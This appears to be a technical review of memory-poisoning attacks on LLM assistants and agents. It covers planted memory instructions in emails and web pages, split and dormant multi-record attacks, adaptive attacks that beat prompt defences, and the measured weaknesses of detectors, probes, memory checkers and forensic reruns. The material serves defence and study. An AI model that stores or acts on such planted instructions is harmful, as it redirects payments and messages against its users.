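Gemini's notices, Copilot's memory page, and the readable files in which OpenClaw and Claude Code store memories give users a chance to spot poisoned memories. If the application displays a notice whenever the memory tool runs, hidden text can't suppress it by telling the model not to mention the new memory, as it could with a remark in the assistant's reply.

To prevent harm, the user has to see the notice, read the entry and realize that it is wrong. The user may not see the notice if the agent works in the background, or if something other than the memory tool changes the store, as in Cisco's attack on Claude Code.

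Whether the user recognizes the error depends on the entry. Rehberger's false memory that he was 102 years old would be obvious to most people, because they know their own age. But a user may not know whether a supplier's new email address is correct, and may rely on the assistant to keep track of such details. Notices are therefore likely to work better against false claims about the user than against false claims about other people or companies.

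There is little evidence on how often users notice such a compromise. Zhang and colleagues assume that users don't routinely inspect an agent's memory, because the chat doesn't display it, some databases are hard to read without special tools, and the amount of stored material grows over weeks of use. These reasons are sensible, but the paper doesn't test the assumption. According to Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language model applications, Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically evaluate user review, correction or deletion.

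None of the studies described so far reports testing how many real users spot a false entry after receiving a memory notice. Developers therefore can't assume that a notice or a memory page will stop an attack, but the claim that users ignore them is also unproven. An experiment could settle much of this by planting obvious and weak-signal entries in volunteers' assistants and recording who reads the notice, who deletes the entry and how long that takes.

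## Can a poisoned memory be stopped before it is stored?

A poisoned memory can often be stopped before it is stored, but not reliably. Some defences stopped almost every attempt on one model but failed against the same attack on another. Detectors built for ordinary prompt injection missed more than half of the poisoned text that reads like normal information.

In the invoice example, an application can try to stop the attacker's email from becoming a memory in five ways. It can scan the email before the model reads it, mark it as outside text, instruct the model not to store such text, examine the model's activations as it reads, and check the proposed note before saving it. Scanning the email covers the attacker's original wording but doesn't show what the assistant will decide to keep. Checking the note covers exactly what would be stored, but by then the model may have rewritten a stranger's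 claim as a fact about the user.

### Scanning the document

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on attacks and harmless cases from MPBench. PIGuard and CommandSans use small language models with 86 million and 279 million parameters. DataFilter uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and PromptArmor prompts a 70-billion-parameter one to look for injected instructions. The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the four for memory poisoning and tested them again.

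| Detector | All attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
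| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor had the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, but it caught weak-signal attacks only half as often as strong-signal ones. DataFilter flagged harmless cases more than twice as often as attacks, so in this test a flagged case was less likely to be an attack than an unflagged one.

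Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement and that the weakness is structural. That conclusion is slightly too negative about CommandSans, whose false positive rate fell from 45% to under 9% while it caught more attacks. PIGuard caught many more weak-signal attacks, but it flagged sixteen times as many harmless cases and caught slightly fewer strong-signal attacks. Adapting PromptArmor made it worse on every measure.

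The results for weak-signal attacks support the structural explanation. After retraining or adaptation, all three detectors caught between 42% and 47% of these attacks, although the largest model has about 800 times as many parameters as the smallest. A notice that the accounts department has a new email address reads the same whether it is true or false. Its truth depends on who owns the address, which a detector cannot determine from the text alone. Training on more examples can teach the detector which subjects attackers tend to write about, but honest people write about the same subjects, which may be why PIGuard's false alarms increased.

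Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap with their own attack emails. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of the emails that gave direct orders but only 6% of those that made the same change through polite requests or false statements. DataFilter detected none of either kind.

Pulipaka and colleagues built a document scanner that gave more encouraging results. An open-weight model reads each document, flags any injected instructions, and outputs the phrases where they begin and end. The application can then cut out that passage and let the assistant read the rest. The researchers tested five models on documents with hidden instructions from 20 templates, half of them aimed at memory. The best, Gemma-4-26B, detected at least 99.9% of the attacks and located 96% to 99% of them. None of the five models flagged a harmless document. A much smaller Gemma model detected 68%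 to 86% of the attacks and located fewer than half.

These scores are much higher than PromptArmor's partly because the test was easier. The templates contained recognizable instructions, such as a memory update hidden in a web page's code, so they resemble MPBench's strong-signal attacks. The test included neither false statements without instructions nor the optimized template that the same researchers used for their main results.

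### How many alarms would be real?

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if poisoned documents are rare. Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 documents, 100 of them poisoned, and PromptArmor performs as it did on MPBench. It would catch about 68 of the poisoned documents and miss 32. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999 documents. The share of alarms that are real would be

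68 / (68 + 999) ≈ 6.4%.

In general, if b is the share of documents that are poisoned, the share of alarms that are real is

(TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With only 10 poisoned documents in 100,000, the share falls to about 0.7%.

The false positive rate matters more than it may seem from the table. PIGuard catches far fewer attacks than PromptArmor, but about 10% of PIGuard's alarms would be real in the first example. After retraining, PIGuard would catch nine more poisoned documents but raise about 5,000 more false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

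PromptArmor's 1% false alarm rate is uncertain. The published percentages fit a test with 300 attacks and 300 harmless cases. If that was the test, 1% means three false alarms, and a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. In the example, about 24% of alarms would be real at the low end of that range and about 2% at the high end.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the application does with flagged documents. If a person reviews each of the 1,067 flagged documents for two minutes, the review takes about 36 hours. If the application hides flagged documents from the assistant, the user loses 999 harmless ones. A milder response is to let the assistant read a flagged document but not save anything from it. The user then loses only some useful memories, but the document could still affect the current session.

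### Marking the text and instructing the model

An application can also let everything through and rely on the model to treat outside text with caution. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions of this approach with the tool-based design, in which the assistant writes its own memories:

- A *simple instruction* at the end of the system prompt tells the model to treat instructions in documents as data and not to update memory from them unless the user confirms.
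- An *optimised instruction* replaces it with longer text that an automated search produced.
- *Marking* puts labels around the document that identify it as untrusted, followed by a reminder not to store anything from it without confirmation.
- A *combination* uses the simple instruction together with marking.

The search for the optimised instruction worked much like the search for the attack. A language model examined cases where the current instruction had failed and proposed a better one. The search penalised instructions for blocking genuine requests to remember something and for excessive length. The final version produced no errors on the last 24 validation cases.

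The researchers then searched again for an attack template, this time with access to the defended prompt. The table gives the write rate for conversation memories under the original attack and then the adapted one.

| Model | No defence | Simple instruction | Optimised instruction | Marking | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
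| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

For DeepSeek with the optimised instruction and the adapted attack, the paper's text gives 21.8% instead of the 25.2% in its tables.

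No defence was best for every model. The simple instruction reduced Gemini's write rate from 89% to zero but left both GPT models above 90%. Against the adapted attack, Kimi was safest with the combination, closely followed by marking alone, while DeepSeek was safest with the optimised instruction. A developer therefore has to test the exact model in use and repeat the test after changing it.

The optimised instruction lost the most protection when the attack changed. Kimi's write rate rose from 6% to 65%, even though an earlier Kimi model was one of the two models used to test instructions during the search. For memories about an agent's actions, Kimi's rate rose from 2.5% to 37.5%. The instruction describes how such attacks are typically worded, so some of its earlier success may have come from matching the original template's wording.

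In several cells, the adapted attack did worse than the original, because the search for a stronger attack does not always find one. A real attacker could use whichever version works better, so the higher number in each cell is the better guide, though a longer search might find an even stronger attack.

How well marking works also depends heavily on the agent. Hermes stored poison in two thirds of MPBench's cases despite the untrusted labels on email, Slack and web content. Pulipaka and colleagues did not report results for the obvious combination of marking and the optimised instruction.

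To check that the two instructions did not block normal use, the researchers gave each model 70 direct requests to remember something under each instruction. The models called the memory tool in 839 of 840 attempts, and the stored text matched the request in 95%. Most mismatches came from shortened or altered wording, not from refusals.

However, none of those requests involved a document, so the test leaves out the cases where the defence is most likely to interfere with normal use. The optimised instruction allows a write only if the user's own typed message explicitly asks for one, so an assistant that follows it should no longer save preferences unprompted. The test does not measure this loss of automatic memory, which is a large part of what these products offer.

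### Reading the model's activations

A document with a hidden memory instruction may leave traces in the model's internal activations even if the reply looks normal. Pulipaka and colleagues trained small classifiers, called *activation probes*, on these activations to tell clean documents from ones with an injected instruction.

The researchers made two poisoned copies of each of 125 documents, one with the attack at the end and one with it at a random position. They ran the texts through six open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. For each layer, they averaged the activations over tokens and trained several kinds of classifier on the result. The best single-layer classifiers reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model. Classifiers usually worked best on the middle and later layers, and combining layers often gave an AUROC above 0.95.

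An AUROC does not say how many attacks a probe catches at an acceptable false positive rate. As an illustration, suppose the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow two normal distributions with the same spread. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.326).

An AUROC of 0.93 then corresponds to catching about 41% of attacks, and 0.99 to about 83%. The real scores may be distributed differently, but the example shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks when false alarms have to be rare.

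The researchers also tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another. When they only reduced both models' activations to a shared set of main directions, the transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54, which is about chance. They then used orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which in its standard form takes both models' activations on the same texts and finds the rotation that best matches one set to the other. With this alignment, the transferred probes reached 0.74 to 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained directly on the second model, so most of the signal carried over.

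Under the same assumption about the scores, a detector in the 0.74 to 0.85 range would catch only 8% to 19% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Transfer is therefore more useful as evidence that different models process these attacks in similar ways than as a ready-made defence.

Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can do this for their own models, as can any developer who hosts an open-weight model. A business that uses a closed model through an online service receives text, so it cannot train a probe on that model or collect the activations required for alignment. It could run each document through a separate open-weight model with a probe attached. This would serve as another document scanner, but would not show how the closed model responded to the text.

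The probes learned to recognize injected instructions rather than false memories in general, so the experiment does not show that they would notice a false fact with no instruction attached. It also does not show whether they would flag a harmless document that asks its readers to remember something, because the clean documents had nothing added to them. The researchers argue that the strong results in later layers reflect how the model processes the attack's purpose and not just its wording, but confirming this would require a test with harmless instructions.

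### Checking the proposed memory

A defence can examine the note itself to judge where its information came from and what harm it could do. Torres and colleagues built such a defence, AM-Sentry, for assistants that handle email and calendars. It offers three alternative policies for saving notes, and it separately screens memories that the agent later retrieves.

The most lenient policy asks a language model whether the information is likely to be useful, and saves it if the answer is yes. The middle policy asks the model for four scores between 0 and 1. These are how identifiable and trusted the origin is (o), how reliable the information is (r), how risky its type is (t), and how useful it is (u). Ordinary code then calculates

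usefulness U = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability V = t × (1 − o)

and saves the memory only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so V = 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 and the policy rejects the memory. Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so V can't exceed 0.1 whatever the source. The middle policy would therefore never reject a stranger's claim about a colleague's new address as too risky. It could still reject the claim as not useful enough, but a colleague's address is useful.

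Under the strictest policy, a model assesses each memory against a checklist of seven items, including sensitivity, source, contradictions with other memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. The policy rejects the memory if the model judges that it could harmfully change the agent's behaviour, for example by redirecting messages. Otherwise, code combines the remaining scores and applies a threshold. A second model then examines the scores and the source information for signs that hidden text manipulated the first model.

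The researchers tested the policies on the descriptive version of their attack, which was the hardest to detect. Without a defence, the agents stored it about 98% of the time.

- The lenient policy still let through about 97% of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, about 80% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and nearly all with Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- The middle policy reduced the rate to between 70% and 84% with Gemini and to 71% at best with GPT-5.4-mini, but hardly helped with DeepSeek.
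- The strictest policy reduced it to an average of 15% with those three models. With Llama 3.1 8B, it let through 77%.

The model that checks memories matters as much as the policy it applies. Llama performed poorly with the longer checklist, and under the lenient policy it blocked attacks and legitimate memories indiscriminately. An application that uses a small, cheap model to check memories may get little protection from a policy that works well with a stronger model.

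AM-Sentry also screens memories when they are retrieved, which gives it another chance to catch poisoned ones. A model rejects memories that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions from untrusted sources, make unverifiable outside claims or contradict trusted information. When the screen was combined with the strictest policy, fewer than 12% of attacks on average changed the agent's behaviour with the three stronger models, and 20% did with Llama.

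To measure how much the defences reduced usefulness, Torres and colleagues gave the agents a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, some of which changed earlier plans, then had them answer questions and carry out tasks. For the A-MEM memory system, the strictest policy or the screen lowered answer scores by at most about 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1 that compares answers with reference answers. Tool-call accuracy changed little. Usefulness fell more for ExpeL, an agent that stores past action plans, and results with Llama varied more.

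The trade-off therefore looks good, but the test may be too small to detect a serious kind of mistake. The rule that blocks an attacker's fake change-of-address notice could also block a genuine one, because both redirect messages. If this happened to one or two items in the week, the average score would barely change, but the assistant might keep writing to an abandoned address.

Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. The optimised instruction also looked nearly perfect on most models until the attack changed, so AM-Sentry's 15% and 12% are not yet evidence that it protects against an attacker who has studied it.

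### Source rules and user confirmation

Dash and colleagues recommend stricter limits on what an agent may store. They also recommend that the application record each entry's source when it is written and keep that record. The application could then quarantine entries from strangers or rank them lower in searches. It could also apply a fixed rule, such as not allowing outside emails to change where invoices go.

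Such rules are only as reliable as the source label. AM-Sentry's middle policy has a language model score the origin, and an attacker's text could mislead that model about who wrote it. Software that handles the email can record the authenticated sender without using a model. Compaction could still lose the label, because one summary may combine the user's words with a stranger's. Even a correct label does not help if the attacker is an employee or has taken over a colleague's account. Torres and colleagues include employees and contractors among their possible attackers, yet AM-Sentry gives internal messages an origin score of 0.8.

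Asking the user to confirm a memory could settle some of these cases. The simple instruction and the marking defence both allow a write if the user confirms it, but Pulipaka and colleagues did not measure the effect of confirmation separately. Weak confirmation can fail, as in Rehberger's attack on Gemini, where the user's "yes" answered a different question from the one the attacker had prepared. A safer design would have the application, not the model, display the exact note and its source with a separate button to approve it. This would prevent an unrelated reply from counting as consent, but the user would still need to know whether the supplier's new address is genuine. For an agent running in the background, the application would have to hold the note until the user returns.

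Asking users about every memory would also make automatic memory much less convenient, and they might start approving notes without reading them. An application could ask only about notes that affect payments, recipients, passwords or security settings. That would cover the invoice note, but not a planted preference for a brand.

### Notes that are harmful only together

All these checks rely on a poisoned memory being harmful by itself, so they can miss a split attack, such as the two notes about the firm's auditors and their email address. The *MemPoison* benchmark compares split attacks with other kinds.

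The benchmark has 1,227 cases at three levels: a single harmful record, several records that cause harm together, and a record that stays inactive until a particular request. The table gives the share of poisoned runs in which the agent responded as the attacker intended, averaged over ten models. The last column gives the share of correct responses in runs without poison.

| Defence | Single record | Several records together | Inactive until a request | Correct without poison |
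|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
| Language model judge before writing | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 93.81% |
| Retrieval weighted by source reliability | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 93.98% |
| Combined defence | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 93.77% |

The consistency check removed about 90% of the successful attacks that used a single record, but only 56% of those split across several. *MemPoison* concludes that checks before writing have a structural blind spot for both split and inactive attacks. Its results support this better for split attacks, since the language model judge removed about three quarters of the inactive attacks, about the same share as for single-record attacks. An inactive memory can still contain an obvious instruction, such as to copy a monthly report to an outside address,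 and a judge can recognize it before the right month arrives. The individual pieces of a split attack need not contain such an obvious instruction.

To confirm that the harm comes from the combination, the researchers removed records from the retrieved set and compared the agent's responses. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the response when they remove one record or the other, and Δ₁₂ the change when they remove both. The interaction is

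Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

Suppose a complete change in the response counts as 1. If the attack needs both records, removing either or both stops it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If one record causes all the harm, Ω = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The average for the split attacks was 0.176, so the records did interact, but far less than in the first case. Removing all the pieces turned 88.9% of the harmful responses back into correct ones.

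A split attack works only if the agent's search returns every piece. With write-time defences in place, 38.59% of split attacks got past the check but failed because the search missed at least one piece. Weighting retrieval by source reliability worked well against split attacks but poorly against the others, because excluding a single piece is enough to stop one. When the search returned all the pieces together, they caused the harmful response in 83.6% of cases.

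A check before writing could in principle compare each new note with those already in the store. But if an attack uses three notes and the store holds 1,000, the check would have to consider the new note together with each of 499,500 pairs of existing notes. An application could reduce the work by comparing only notes about the same person, account or task, but it might miss a connection that the agent later makes.

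The problem is much smaller at retrieval, when perhaps ten notes enter the context and one model can read them all at once. AM-Sentry's screen mostly judges each retrieved memory separately, so it might approve every piece of a split attack. A screen that checked what the whole set would lead the agent to do would have a better chance of catching the attack, but the poisoned notes would remain in storage for the next session.

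## How can a compromise already in storage be found and removed?

A developer can find a poisoned entry by checking it against its source, comparing it with other memories, or rerunning a suspicious task without it. In tests, these methods either missed many poisoned entries or flagged many clean ones, or the tests covered only part of the problem. Deleting one entry may not be enough, because the assistant may have already copied the poisoned content into other entries or files.

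A search after the write does have one advantage over a filter before it, because it can use evidence that has appeared since. Nothing had gone wrong yet when the email about invoices arrived, but a month later a customer may have asked why a stranger received a copy.

### Reviewing stored entries

The simplest audit is to open the source of each entry and check whether its author could know or decide what the entry states. The invoice note would fail, because a stranger's email can't establish what the user wants. The audit requires a link from each entry to its source. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a proposed memory design, keeps these links in a graph and labels every claim with its kind, authority and scope. The agent can then use a claim only for purposes its labels support. Attacks on this design succeeded in 1.5% to 6.2% of cases across four models.

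A reviewer who doesn't know where a stored entry came from can judge it only by its wording. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *A-MemGuard* that detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories in Agent Security Bench, an earlier benchmark, because the entries often looked harmless in isolation.

A reviewer can also look for contradictions, such as two addresses for the same accounts department. But a contradiction doesn't show which address is false, and a genuine change of address creates one too. If the false note is the first on its subject, it contradicts nothing. *MemGuard* (2026), a separate system from A-MemGuard, links conflicting records and archives outdated ones. It improved task success over the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but task success doesn't measure how many poisoned records the system finds.

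Some attacks may be easier to find from the pattern of writes than from the stored text. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) proposes a detector that examines metadata for signs of coordinated writes, for example by an attacker who controls several accounts. It would find little evidence of coordination in the invoice example, where one email produced one note.

### Comparing the conclusions from several memories

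A-MemGuard examines what each memory would lead the agent to do. It works at retrieval, in five steps:

1. The application retrieves several memories related to the request, four in the main tests.
2. The model reasons from each memory separately and reduces the result to a short chain of entities and relations.
3. A judge model works out a consensus from all the chains and decides whether each one is consistent with it.
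4. The application leaves out memories whose chains are inconsistent and stores those chains as "lessons".
5. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with the lessons and reconsiders if the plan resembles one.

Suppose three memories of past invoices lead an agent to send an invoice only to the customer, while a poisoned note leads it to add an outside address. The chain of reasoning based on the note then stands out from the other three, even though the note's text looks ordinary.

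Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison, which plants malicious examples for an agent to look up. They used a health-record agent and an agent that answers questions from the StrategyQA dataset, each with two models and two search methods, DPR and REALM. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without A-MemGuard, then with it.

| Agent, model and search method | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success end to end | Accuracy on harmless requests |
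|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Health records, Llama, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| Health records, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Health records, Llama, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 20.0% → 2.0% | 36.0% → 23.3% | 63.0% → 76.7% |
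| StrategyQA, Llama, DPR | 37.5% → 0% | 48.1% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 66.0% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 25.0% → 5.9% | 28.2% → 18.0% | 71.1% → 77.3% |
| StrategyQA, Llama, REALM | 31.6% → 17.9% | 53.8% → 34.4% | 59.5% → 54.2% |

The paper's abstract claims a cut in attack success of over 95%, which is true at the retrieval stage for the health-record agent. End to end, the cut was 64% to 94% for that agent and only 11% to 36% on StrategyQA. The health-record percentages are consistent with a test of 47 questions, in which case a single question would be 2.1%. Most end-to-end attack success rates are far above the retrieval rates, so poison that got past the filter can't explain all the remaining failures. Some may be ordinary mistakes that the measure counts as successful attacks.

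In a second test, Wei and colleagues used MINJA, an attack that an ordinary user can carry out just by asking questions, on an agent answering questions from the MMLU benchmark. A-MemGuard reduced MINJA's success rate from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. AgentPoison and MINJA both predate A-MemGuard, so neither test used an attack designed to defeat it.

Reasoning from every memory separately raised token use on the health-record benchmark from about 3,600 to 7,800. *MIND* (2026) proposes a competing filter that doesn't call a language model for each check, and reports that it is 70.4% faster than A-MemGuard.

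Wei and colleagues report attack success and accuracy, but not how many harmless memories the filter removes. In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the filter's official code on health-record queries and found that it flagged 72% to 81% of retrieved poisoned records but also 41% to 48% of retrieved harmless ones. If one of four retrieved records is poisoned, then at the average rates the filter would flag 0.76 poisoned records and 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 harmless ones per request, so about 64% of flagged records would be harmless. An agent may still answer correctly from the remaining records, which could explain why accuracy often held up. But a developer who deleted every flagged record would lose many harmless ones.

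The method also assumes that most of the retrieved memories are sound. With Llama and DPR on health records, end-to-end attack success was 42% when the agent retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight. If the agent retrieves only one, there is nothing to compare, so *MemForm* (2026) had to skip the check in such cases when it adapted A-MemGuard to its benchmark. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when consistent forged entries become the majority, because the check then treats the poison as the consensus. Poison that copies itself could gradually create such a majority.

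A defence's effectiveness also depends on the model. In *SAFE-Mem*'s tests, A-MemGuard stopped half of the attacks that had succeeded on GPT-5.6-terra without a defence, but fewer than a fifth of those on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, was also more vulnerable to begin with, as 49.8% of undefended attacks on it succeeded, compared with 26.7% on GPT-5.6-terra.

When A-MemGuard catches a poisoned memory, it keeps the memory out of the current context but leaves it in storage, so the filter has to catch it again next time. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which proposes a way to repair poisoned memory, describes A-MemGuard as an online defence because it filters what the agent has retrieved. A flag is better treated as a reason to investigate an entry than as proof that it is malicious.

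### Watching what the agent does over time

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that no single session contains evidence of both the injection and its later use. A monitor therefore has to carry information from one session to the next.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ShadowMem, a monitor that keeps security notes across the steps of one run, separate from the agent's memory. For example, it might record that a document is confidential and, two steps later, that an email recipient works for another company. It can then block the email, even though each step looked routine.

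At step t, a memory manager M updates the notes, and a judge J approves or rejects the agent's next action:

m_t = M(m_{t−1}, s_{t−1})

d_t = J(a_t | m_t)

Here m_t is the set of notes, s_{t−1} is the previous step, a_t is the proposed action and d_t is the decision. Because the judge reads short notes instead of the whole history, token use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. ShadowMem used about 7,000 extra tokens per task, compared with 12,900 for a judge that read the full history.

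The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do both jobs and used it to monitor an agent running on GPT-5.1. The tasks came from SHADE-Arena, a set of office and computer tasks with malicious versions. In the main test, a malicious user led the agent through a series of harmless-looking tool calls. ShadowMem reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. In a second test, where the malicious instructions were in outside content, the attack success rate fell to zero and the agent completed 73% of harmless tasks, about as many as without a monitor.

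Training was essential. Before it, ShadowMem stopped every attack in the main test by rejecting every harmless task too.

The figures for the main test are consistent with 2 successes in 24 attacks and 17 completed tasks out of 18. By a standard 95% interval, the true attack success rate could be from 1% to 27%, and the share of harmless tasks left uncompleted could be up to 27%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the design and the monitor's prompts. Attack success stayed at 8.3% when the attacker targeted either the manager or the judge, and rose to 12.5% when the attacker targeted both.

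These results don't show that ShadowMem can find a poisoned memory. The researchers exclude memory poisoning from their work, and the monitor starts each run with empty notes. If the assistant sent an invoice a week after reading the attacker's email, ShadowMem would have no note of the email. A developer could keep the notes between sessions, but attackers could then poison those too. The untrained version of ShadowMem often wrote attackers' false claims of approval into its notes as fact.

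### Rerunning a task without the suspected entry

An investigator who suspects a particular entry can repeat the task with and without it. If the harmful action happens only when the entry is present, the entry probably contributed. The *MemPoison* benchmark used this method to study split attacks. The reruns need the same model, instructions, tool results and other memories as the original, and a test environment that doesn't send real payments or emails.

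One rerun without a suspect entry is rarely enough to show whether that entry was the poison, because a model may ignore poison in its context. In MemoryDojo, agents with Mem0 acted on plain attack text in only 14% of the sessions that retrieved it. At that rate, a single rerun would look normal 86% of the time even if the investigator had removed the wrong entry. The formula for the number of tests needed to reveal poison also gives the number of normal reruns needed to rule out a wrong removal with 95% confidence. Mem0 requires 20 reruns, while Letta with optimised text, where the rate was 64%, requires only 3. The investigator first has to estimate the rate by rerunning the task with the entry in place. Checking ten retrieved memories one by one at Mem0's rate would take 200 further reruns.

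Removing one suspect entry at a time can make a malicious entry look harmless if copies of it remain and still cause the behavior. The investigator should therefore also test each suspect entry with the others removed.

| Cause of the harmful action | Result of removing one suspect | Result of keeping only one suspect |
|---|---|---|
| One poisoned entry | The action stops only if the investigator removes that entry | The action occurs only with that entry |
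| Two copies, either of which is enough | The action continues | The action occurs with either copy |
| Two pieces that work only together | The action stops when either piece is missing | The action does not occur |

Two complete copies have an interaction measure Ω, as defined in *MemPoison*, of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, because removing either copy alone has no effect, while removing both has the full effect.

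The same procedure can trace a false answer to a planted document. In the PoisonedRAG attack, five planted texts could fill all five places in the context, so removing one would leave four with the same claim. The investigator would have to remove all five and search again, since the next five results might include more planted texts.

### From a suspicious payment to its source

In a hypothetical case, an assistant pays a supplier's $4,800 bill on 20 May. The supplier reports that the money has not arrived, and nobody at the firm recognizes the account that received it.

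The log of tool calls shows which session made the payment and which account number it used. That session's saved context contains the number in a memory entry about the supplier. According to the memory's change history, the assistant wrote the entry on 2 April, in a session where it read an email about the supplier's "new bank". The mail server's records show that the email came from an unrelated domain.

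The investigator then works forwards from 2 April. The retrieval log lists two other sessions that had the entry in context. In one, the assistant paid an earlier bill to the same account and saved a record of the completed payment in the memory store. In the other, it copied the account number into a shared supplier file outside the memory store.

| Question | Log that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which session made the payment? | Tool calls with their arguments, times and session identifiers |
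| Where did the account number come from? | The full context, including memories, files and tool results |
| When did the entry appear or change? | Memory change history, with old versions and the session behind each write |
| Who supplied the claim? | The content read in that session, and the authenticated sender from the mail server |
| Where did the claim go next? | Items supplied to every later session, and changes to memory and files |
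| What other harm followed? | Outgoing messages, payments and use of credentials by the affected sessions |

A text search for the account number would find all three items here, but it would miss a note such as "pay this supplier at its new bank". The investigator can find paraphrases by treating everything an affected session wrote as suspect, then doing the same for every session that retrieved any of it. Computer security has long used this approach, called *taint tracking*, and *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* adapts it to agent memory.

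The log has to cover everything that entered the context, not just search results. Yang and colleagues give an example from Memora, a memory system that links facts to the sessions they came from. A search returned 12 facts, none of them the poisoned item, but the system also supplied 7 linked records of past sessions, one of which contained the poison.

Logs must also last longer than the delay before the harm. In the invented case, that delay was 48 days, so keeping transcripts for 30 days would not be enough.

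### Why deleting the first entry may fail

In MemoryDojo, poison can return through the original entries (persistence), entries poisoned in later sessions (propagation), or both. The table covers the runs with GPT-5.6 Luna in which all tasks were in one domain and the attack text was optimised. All figures are shares of the later sessions that retrieved poison.

| Memory system | Persistence only | Propagation only | Both | Any later copy |
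|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37.2% | 13.3% | 49.6% | 62.8% |
| Graphiti | 62.7% | 17.5% | 19.8% | 37.3% |
| Letta | 46.5% | 0.6% | 52.9% | 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 53.9% | 4.3% | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| Memora | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% | 52.3% |

The last column is the sum of "propagation only" and "both", calculated before rounding. The context therefore contained at least one later copy, with or without an original, in 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison. Removing only the originals from those contexts would have left some poison behind.

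Yang and colleagues did not test deletion, so these percentages are not failure rates for it. Deleting the original early enough could prevent later copies from forming, and a remaining copy might have less influence alone than alongside the original. But deletion can also free a place in the search results, and a copy that previously ranked too low might then enter the context, so some "persistence only" sessions could still retrieve poison after the deletion.

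A "persistence only" compromise can still leave more than one entry to delete. In one Letta run, the first write put the attacker's instruction in two places: the core memory, which Letta always loads, and a searchable archive. The copy in core memory was still the first item supplied before session 20. Deleting that copy would have left the one in the archive.

Some later copies of the poison are in older entries that were harmless until the memory system rewrote them to include it. Deleting such an entry also removes its genuine information, so restoring the previous version is better if the change history has one.

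### Deletion, rollback or a full reset

| Method | What the user loses | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting identified entries | Those entries, including any genuine content mixed into them | Paraphrased copies, linked records, altered files, the original email |
| Rolling back memory to a snapshot | Everything the assistant has learned since the snapshot | Poison older than the snapshot, and changes outside the memory store |
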